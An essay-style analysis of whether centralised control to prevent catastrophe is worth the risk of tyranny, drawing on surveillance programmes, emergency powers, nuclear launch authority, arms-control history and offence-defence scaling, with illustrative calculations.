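Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, which still collected 434 million records covering more than 19 million telephone numbers in 2018, according to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, states that only two of the 15 intelligence reports based on these records between 2015 and 2019 gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to check somebody and take no further action, and the other led to an investigation.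 The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the rules.

British evidence is more favourable to surveillance. David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined numerous case studies for his *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) and found a "proven operational case" for intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records of them, and holding large sets of personal data. He found that other methods could sometimes have done the same job, but would often have been slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. His remit did not include whether the powers were desirable. Liberty, a civil rights organisation, replied that Anderson had shown that the powers were useful, but not that they were necessary.

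The British and American findings are compatible. Anderson considered more kinds of data than the American board did, and more uses for it, including cyber-defence and catching child sex abusers. He also asked whether the powers helped, while the board looked for cases in which the records had changed the outcome.

None of this settles whether Bostrom's much more intrusive High-tech Panopticon would work. It would record what people's hands were doing, which telephone records cannot show. It would also be worth having if it stopped a single attack that would have killed billions, and seven years without such an attack could not show whether it would. However, its main job would be to find unknown plotters, and the American programme was worst at that. Collecting more information also would not fix the failure New America describes, in which agencies often did not understand or share what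 they already knew, as with two of the September 11 hijackers.

The American board saw no evidence of deliberate abuse, which counts against the idea that officials will quickly turn such a system on their opponents. But it concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. The NSA had run it for years, first on presidential orders and then on secret court orders, and the public found out only when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in June 2013.

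### Emergencies that outlast their cause

During the first wave of Covid-19, 99 governments declared states of emergency. *This time is different?*, a study of those decisions, finds that the main predictor of a declaration was how much power the government stood to gain, and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Governments may have acted before they knew how severe the epidemic would be, but the result still fits the critics' suspicions.

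Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis. Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy normally had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 7 per cent. The comparison to a fever is a good one, since an emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause of further decline. It can be a symptom because a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has good reason to declare an emergency.

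The pandemic was a large test of these fears, and most governments did not use it to entrench themselves. In 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding*, from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, listed 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that, according to later assessments, the pandemic did not add to the worldwide decline in 2020 and had only a limited effect in 2021, although it deepened existing problems in some countries.

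*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, about 13 per cent, and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate the constitution. During the pandemic, however, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, according to *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026). Stronger rule of law was also associated with a higher risk, so good institutions evidently do not guarantee that a government will stay within the law in a crisis.

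El Salvador is the best recent case for emergency rule, and one of the most worrying. Its government suspended several constitutional rights in March 2022, after a surge of gang killings. Infobae's *El Salvador cerró noviembre con cuatro homicidios intencionales, según la PNC* (2026) reports a police count of four homicides in November 2026. In November 2018 there were often between five and 13 a day, and five a day would have come to 150 for the month. Killings had already fallen considerably before 2022, so the emergency does not explain the whole difference.

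El Salvador's state of emergency has also done great harm. The authorities have detained more than 93,000 people and convicted a little over 12,500, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). Amnesty International counted at least 470 deaths in custody by July 2026, according to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026). The emergency has probably prevented more deaths than it has caused, but that comparison leaves out innocent people who have spent years in prison.

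El Salvador's state of emergency expires every 30 days unless the legislature renews it. In November 2026 the legislature did so for the 57th time, by 57 votes to one, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). In September the assembly had justified an earlier renewal by the results so far, while the decree cited continuing drug trafficking. If both success and remaining crime justify renewal, it is hard to see what could end the emergency.

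Hungary shows that voters can end a state of emergency. Viktor Orbán's government began ruling by decree during the pandemic in 2020, and in 2022 gave the war in Ukraine as a new reason. Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*, reports that this ended in May 2026, a month after Orbán lost an election. Voters could still remove him after years of emergency powers. But such powers can outlast the ruler who introduced them, because a successor may also find them useful. The new government extended a separate emergency over migration, which dates from 2016, even though Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it are absent.

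### Nuclear secrecy and the president's launch power

The United States built permanent institutions around nuclear weapons, a danger to civilisation. The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the American system of secrecy in *Restricted Data* (2021). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about designing and making nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, unless officials released it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Secrecy may have done more to delay poorer states and terrorists, who had fewer spies and scientists, but its effect is hard to separate from that of controls on uranium and plutonium.

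The president's sole power to order a nuclear launch began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. During the Cold War, the same arrangement came to mean that nobody could stop the president from ordering a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the air force removed him from missile duty.

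Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that letting the US president launch nuclear weapons alone violates the constitutional rule that Congress declares war. The usual defence is that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, which leaves too little time for a debate before retaliating. But somebody planning a first strike usually has time to consult others, so the need for speed is a poor reason to let a president start a nuclear war alone.

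Yet no president has used the nuclear arsenal to stay in office. The nuclear case supports the critics' claims that such powers become permanent and unaccountable, but it gives much less support to their claim that these powers entrench rulers. Control of nuclear weapons is also a narrower power than mass surveillance, which would help a ruler against domestic opponents in a way that missiles cannot.

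### Why a world tyranny might never fall

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst case, a totalitarian world state, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China changed from within, after the deaths of Stalin and Mao brought less committed leaders to power, and the visible wealth of freer countries further weakened those leaders' faith in their system. A totalitarian world state would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours. It would still face the problem of succession, but Caplan thought technology might solve this by extending a dictator's life or testing possible successors for loyalty.

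He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 25 per cent if a world government of some kind emerged, and at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall. These are one economist's guesses, but they show how much he thought the risk depended on whether people had other countries to go to.

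AI could remove other weaknesses of dictatorship. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases then reduced unrest. But coups topple more dictators than protests do. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. Replacing the soldiers and officials who might plot a coup with machines would therefore address most of the threat to a dictator, whereas cameras that identify protesters address a fairly small part of it.

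That evidence makes Caplan's fear more plausible than it was in 2008, but a few years of less unrest in Chinese cities cannot show that a regime could last for centuries. AI systems can also fail, and the people who maintain them might plot against the rulers.

### How much risk of capture is worth taking

A simple illustration shows what someone has to believe in order to support a central authority. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year in an open world and 0.05 per cent under the authority. These figures are invented. The chance of getting through a century is

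Open world: 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.819

Central authority: 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

Now suppose there is a one-off chance c that a tyrant captures the authority at the start and keeps it permanently, and that this is as bad as extinction. The authority is worth having only if

0.951 × (1 − c) > 0.819

so c must be below about 14 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

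| Assumption | Highest one-off capture risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 14% |
| The authority cuts the yearly risk only to 0.15% | 5% |
| The danger lasts 10 years instead of 100 | 1.5% |
| The danger lasts 1,000 years | 78% |
| Capture is half as bad as extinction | 29% |
| Capture is worse than extinction, with a value of −1 | 7% |

The surveillance evidence matters for the second row, because a system that misses most unknown plotters would justify only a small risk of tyranny. The third row gives people who expect good defences to arrive soon a reason to oppose such a system, since they would be accepting a permanent danger in exchange for a few years of protection.

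Over a thousand years, the balance shifts towards the authority. Even if the capture risk is 25 per cent, as Caplan guessed, the authority has a 45 per cent chance of avoiding both disasters on these invented figures, against 14 per cent in the open world. Caplan would probably not be persuaded, since he thought endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction and did not think the dangers of an open world were this large.

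Treating capture as a single gamble also understates the risk, because emergency powers tend to pass from one government to the next, and each could misuse them. If capture can happen in any year, then, as with Craig's world state, its yearly risk has to stay below the yearly risk the authority removes. Here that is about 0.15 per cent, or one capture every 670 years on average. Few constitutional governments have lasted even a third of that time, so nobody can point to a record that meets this standard.

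### Safeguards

Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020) argues that watchdogs and sunset clauses, which make powers expire unless renewed, help prevent indefinite restrictions. But renewal can easily become routine, as El Salvador's 57 renewals show. The American telephone programme needed a new court order about every 90 days, or roughly 30 orders between May 2006 and January 2014.

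The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder, with the required majority eventually rising to 80 per cent. That would restrain a divided legislature, but it would have made no difference in El Salvador, where 57 of 60 members voted for the latest extension. A sunset clause would be more demanding if the government had to produce evidence that the power had worked, judged by a test the legislature had set in advance. The expiry date of the second American telephone programme at least made Congress consider what the programme had achieved.

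Dividing control among several bodies works only if they are independent. El Salvador's president needs the assembly's approval, but his own party dominates the assembly. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This may be because a stricter rule is easier to break, so the finding is not a reason to abolish second chambers. But it suggests that a government in a hurry may ignore a veto that has only legal force. Divided control seems most promising where it can be enforced physically, as with launch codes held by separate people, and where there is time to use it. If Congress had to approve a nuclear first strike, there would be time for it to do so.

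Audits have a mixed record. The American oversight board got full cooperation from the intelligence agencies and wrote a frank report. But its only full-time member took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the leak that revealed the NSA's telephone programme. The NSA had by then been collecting the records for more than eleven years. The board could only recommend changes, and Common Dreams (2015) reported that a year after it advised ending the programme, the official status of that recommendation was "Not implemented". Anderson's main proposal was a panel of independent technical experts with security clearance, arguing that his own findings would soon be out of date. An auditor of Bostrom's system would need that expertise and the power to switch the system off.

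Monitoring dangerous materials instead of people avoids much of the problem. A register of DNA orders or enriched uranium would tell a dictator almost nothing about who had attended a protest. It would miss a weapon made from common materials, so it would prevent less. Suppose that it halved the yearly risk in the illustration to 0.1 per cent, and carried a 1 per cent risk of capture. The chance of avoiding both disasters for a century would be

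0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.99 ≈ 0.896

The central authority would then be the better choice only if its risk of capture were below about 6 per cent, instead of 14. Advocates of the more intrusive system need to compare it with narrower controls like these, as well as with doing nothing.

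## Whether rival states have managed to restrain themselves

A register of enriched uranium protects people only if every country that can enrich uranium takes part. Governments first discussed such controls in the 1940s, while the United States was building the first atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up, but the talks failed. States have since agreed to limit biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, weather warfare and the chemicals that destroy ozone, with mixed results.

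### Bohr's open world

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the atomic bomb project had advanced. In a memorandum of July 1944, he warned President Roosevelt that any temporary advantage from the bomb might matter less than "a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted the Americans and British to consult the Soviet Union, then their ally, before the bomb was ready. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces long extracts from this memorandum and two others.

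Bohr thought an early approach would look like friendly advice, but if the Americans waited until they had a bomb, the same proposal would look like coercion, "in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". He wanted every major industrial and military enterprise open to international control, and thought this practical because making the explosive took such distinctive efforts. He expected openness to expose cheating and also to reduce suspicion, because countries could see how others lived and what they were building.

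Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944. In a note partly reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they kept the project secret and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies were already inside the project, so Stalin knew about it even though he received no offer.

In 1948 Bohr urged the American government to offer full mutual openness at once. A government that refused, he argued, would be admitting that it doubted its own cause. He made the proposal public in June 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and President Truman had announced work on a far more powerful one.

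Openness would have demanded much more of the Soviet Union than of the West. Bohr conceded that it would require greater changes in "administrative practices" in countries that had developed in seclusion. That phrase understated what Stalin would have had to give up, since he ruled partly by controlling what people knew. Still, an offer in 1944 would have risked few secrets that Soviet spies were not already stealing, and nobody can know how Stalin would have answered.

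### Owning the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out controls. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants worked almost full time for seven weeks, and their proposal became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

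Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* they concluded unanimously that no system relying on inspection alone could give security. Many of the steps to a power station and to a bomb are the same, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its operators intended. A single plant of one type might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists. The work would be too dreary to attract good people, and the inspectors would soon know less than the engineers they were watching.

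Some invented figures illustrate the problem. Suppose countries run 100 plants and one of them is secretly diverting material. Inspectors raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time at a guilty plant and 2 per cent of the time at an innocent one. They can expect 0.8 genuine alarms and about two false ones, so an alarm has a chance of being right of only

0.8 / (0.8 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 29 per cent

A government accused on that evidence could plausibly deny everything, and its rivals might start their own secret programmes in case it was lying.

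Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run every activity they classed as dangerous: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. A country that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the law, and nobody would have to prove what the mine was for. The Authority would also have to be a leader in nuclear research, because its staff could not recognise a secret factory that used a process they had never heard of.

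Countries and companies could keep the safer activities under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and generating power from "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would run the dangerous reactors that made this fuel. These would generate about one kilowatt for each kilowatt from the safer power reactors, so the Authority would produce roughly half of all atomic power.

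The consultants relied a good deal on denaturing, which means making nuclear material unusable in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing technically impossible. That seems too sweeping, since many power stations today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but nobody has found a comparably simple way to make plutonium unusable in one.

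The Authority would have no army, so the consultants wanted its plants and stockpiles distributed among countries to maintain a strategic balance. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and could seize the plants on theirs. The plan would therefore warn countries of a seizure but could not guarantee to prevent one. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

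All this depended on uranium. Barnard and colleagues observed that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, which is close to Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. They also thought people might never learn to reproduce the reactions that power the sun, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need an ordinary atomic bomb to set them off.

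### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch presented his version of the plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the consultants had deliberately avoided both enforcement and the veto that each of the five great powers held in the UN Security Council. Baruch, however, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and wanted no country to be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system of control was working, according to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

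Time reported that delegates warmly approved of the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause may also have made little difference because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

The order of the plan's steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its deposits while the Americans still had their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that it would have to give up both immediately under the plan.

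The consultants' plan already left the Soviet Union to take more of the early risk. Critics often blame Baruch for this, and he did make the terms harsher, but the consultants had also made control of raw materials the first task. They reassured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the Americans would have to disclose at the start might save a well-equipped rival at most one year out of five.

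The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing nearly the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The Security Council veto would stay. The plan would have disarmed the only country with atomic bombs before anybody could check on the others. In July Gromyko argued that no inspection could guarantee peace, only cooperation among nations, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

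The Soviet position later shifted slightly. In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose all verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

At the end of December 1946 the Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet consent, so it went no further. According to Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the Commission admitted deadlock in May 1948 and the talks stopped in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had a bomb.

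### The turn to secrecy

The United States had chosen secrecy well before then. The secrecy rules of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act ended even the wartime partnership with Britain, although Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

Attempts at secrecy sometimes revealed what they were meant to hide. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the bomb project meant to show scientists what they could discuss. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem with the plutonium reactors, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had the passage cut from the second. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

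American officials also misjudged how long secrecy would delay other countries. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came about four years after the first American one. Groves still insisted in 1948 that Soviet industry was too backward, writing that "she uses axle grease where we use fine lubricating oils". The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

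### Why the talks failed

Holloway's evidence suggests that Stalin was the obstacle to agreement. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his interest in the 1946 talks was largely to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is strong evidence about 1946 but weaker evidence about 1944, before Hiroshima had shown Stalin what the weapon could do and what it was like to be without one.

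Many Americans were also reluctant to give up the bomb. Their army was shrinking quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the government would not surrender its atomic deterrent without controls it trusted, according to OSTI, the scientific information office of the US Department of Energy. Wu faults American officials for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and thinking too little about what the Soviet Union would need in order to accept it.

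Even well-meaning negotiators would have faced a dilemma over inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have put the Soviet Union in unacceptable danger by showing foreigners how weak it was. The stages made matters worse, because the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets at the beginning, while the Americans would have given up their bombs only at the end. If Soviet leaders thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the Americans would carry on at each of four stages, the chance of reaching the end would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

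Sears used the case to support his theory that states fail to protect humanity when they fear a rival more than the weapon. The case fits his theory, but it fits the other explanations too. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. That makes the case a poor guide to which cause matters most. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the talks, and think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. The case also weakens Bohr's claim that secrecy was the main obstacle, because Stalin knew a great deal about the American project and distrusted the Americans anyway.

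### Banning germ weapons without inspectors

A quarter of a century later, the same rivals agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other states to act. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins for hostile purposes, though they may keep them for medicine and defence.

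Agreement on the Biological Weapons Convention was easy partly because the American government thought it was giving up very little. Biological weapons are slow and hard to control, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The negotiators also avoided the issue of inspection, which the 1946 talks had failed over, by leaving inspectors out of the convention. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

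The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors, and it secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the time it joined. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the authorities blamed bad meat. Some American scientists found that explanation plausible for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

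Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had really ended their biological weapons programme. If his account is accurate, the case supports Bohr's argument for openness as well as the argument for stricter enforcement. Inspectors could have made cheating harder and also shown Soviet officials that the American programme was over.

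States spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch determined cheats and might expose commercial and defence secrets. Barnard and colleagues had raised both problems in 1946 when writing about atomic energy. Their remedy, international ownership, is hardly practical for biological weapons, because germs reproduce and an ordinary vaccine plant can produce them. The convention has still had some effect. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and one that wants them has to hide its work from its own public and scientists as well as from foreigners.

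### Limiting nuclear weapons to a few states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less ambitious than the plans of 1946. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

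In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of the difference, since many countries never wanted a bomb and others, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection. But the treaty gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb, which removed a common reason to start. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had already built and joined the treaty in 1991.

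Countries still own their reactors under this system, an arrangement Barnard and colleagues thought hopeless. Some of what followed proved them right. India, which never joined, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But these are a handful of failures among more than 180 countries, so inspection has worked much better than Barnard and colleagues expected. This may be partly because most of the inspected countries were not great powers.

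The treaty also divides states into two classes. The five recognised nuclear states are the permanent members of the Security Council, and the treaty does not require them to accept the inspections required of all other members. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons lost much of their power to press for disarmament by threatening to let it lapse. The United States and Russia have destroyed most of their Cold War warheads, but mainly under agreements with each other, and both still have thousands.

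Giving up weapons has not always made a country safer. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so keeping them might not have deterred anyone, but a government deciding whether to disarm today will still notice that Ukraine was invaded after giving them up.

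### Weather and ozone

The convention against hostile weather modification, which Cremer and Kemp cite as a success, has held for nearly 50 years. The American cloud-seeding campaign in Vietnam had shown that armies might use such methods, but not that they worked very well, so states gave up little by renouncing them. The convention covers only techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and it would be difficult to prove that an enemy had caused a particular storm. It is a good example of states banning a weapon before anybody depends on it, but weak evidence of how they would behave if weather control were decisive in war.

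Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main gases while researchers were still establishing what caused this loss, and they later agreed to phase the gases out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and production of the controlled gases has fallen by about 99 per cent.

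Several things made the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of ozone-depleting gases easier than atomic control. A few companies made most of the gases and could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Poorer countries got extra time and money to comply. No government saw a rival's supply of the gases as a military threat.

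Outsiders could also check compliance from a distance, whereas the inspectors proposed in 1946 would have had to question engineers. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China without entering any factories. Emissions then fell.

### What the record supports

| Case | Did states agree on the danger? | Could others check compliance? | What did restraint cost? | Who kept privileges? | Did it hold? |
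|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1944–49 | Yes, but each feared its rival more | Only with very intrusive access | The most powerful weapon in existence | The United States, during the transition | No agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Largely | Hardly at all | Little for the United States; the Soviet Union judged otherwise | Nobody formally, though great powers can veto an investigation | Broken on a huge scale; the norm survives |
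| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, about further spread | Fairly well at declared sites | A possible deterrent, for states without one | Five nuclear-weapon states | Mostly |
| Weather modification convention | Broadly | With difficulty | Very little | Nobody | Apparently |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, increasingly | Yes, from the air | Modest, thanks to substitutes | Poorer countries, temporarily | Yes, with some cheating |

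Agreeing that a weapon is dangerous hasn't been enough to make rival states restrain themselves. American and Soviet officials both said in 1946 that atomic weapons threatened civilisation, but the two countries still entered a nuclear arms race. States have restrained themselves most reliably when they gave up little by it or when others could check that they were complying.

Supporters of a world state, such as Craig, can read the record as showing that voluntary restraint fails when the stakes are highest. Their best evidence is the Soviet germ programme, which continued after the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of a decisive weapon without a world government. The treaty appeals to national security, as Lewis-Jones thinks any such effort must, because most countries are safer if their neighbours have no nuclear weapons.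 Concerns about national security defeated the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, but they have since helped states reach narrower agreements.

Advocates of openness can point to the ozone case, in which scientists published measurements that anyone could repeat. They can also point out that the worst known violation of any of these treaties came from a closed society that could punish people for talking. However, few weapons leave traces that air samplers in other countries can detect.

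The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped entrench a hierarchy of states, as critics of concentrated power fear, but it has also probably prevented several countries from getting the bomb. The two effects are hard to separate, since the nuclear powers supported the treaty partly because it let them keep their weapons. In 2017 other countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

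Five cases are far too few to establish how often restraint works. If the last three count as successes, a true success rate of only 30 per cent would still produce at least three successes in five about 16 per cent of the time, and a rate of 80 per cent would produce three or fewer about 26 per cent of the time. The cases are also not independent, since the same two superpowers dominated most of them. Some of the successes may be violations that nobody has discovered; the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, would have looked much better in 1985 than it does now.

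Survival also biases the sample, because people can study only the failures of restraint that humanity survived. The absence of smaller disasters is more informative. If there had been a 3 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that left most people alive, the chance of 80 years without one would be 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 45 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a high risk of limited nuclear war, but much weaker evidence against a high risk of a war that would kill everyone.

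## Whether defence keeps up when dangerous knowledge spreads

Research papers and computer programs can reach anyone, including people and governments that no treaty restrains. Advocates of openness such as Deutsch and Tabarrok expect freely shared knowledge to help defenders more than attackers, because more people can look for a remedy. They seem to be right about some technologies and wrong about others, and computer security in 2026 offers the most evidence.

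### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause a given harm compared with preventing it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an invader needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1.

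Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that doubling both the attacker's and the defender's budgets often changes the balance between them a great deal, which would not happen if the balance were a fixed ratio. For example, an army can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them, the defender finds and fixes D, and both search at random. The average number of flaws left for the attacker to use is

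A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number falls to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen when both use similar automated tools.

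The defender gains only because it can eventually defend every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles. If it fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of working, one missile in ten gets through on average. Ten missiles would produce one hit and a hundred would produce ten, so the damage grows as both sides add weapons. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

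*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for the damage attacks do or the temptation to strike first. It questions how useful it is to decide which side is ahead, since the aim should be to strengthen defence either way. That is sensible for general policy, but somebody deciding whether to publish a discovery still has to judge which side it would help more.

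### Publishing biological research

By December 2011 two research teams, one in Rotterdam and one led from Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to know whether the wild virus could start a human pandemic. That month an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The researchers paused such experiments in January 2012. A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication in February. In March, after reading revised versions, the advisory board also supported publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to six for the other. The journals had published both by the end of June.

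Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had a workable way to send the details only to people who needed them, and many scientists had already seen the papers. Nobody is known to have misused the research, but experts still disagree about how much it has helped. The journals were poorly placed to make the decision, because the altered viruses already existed by the time the papers reached them. A funding body could have asked the same questions before the work began, and in 2017 the US health department introduced a review of that kind for some proposals.

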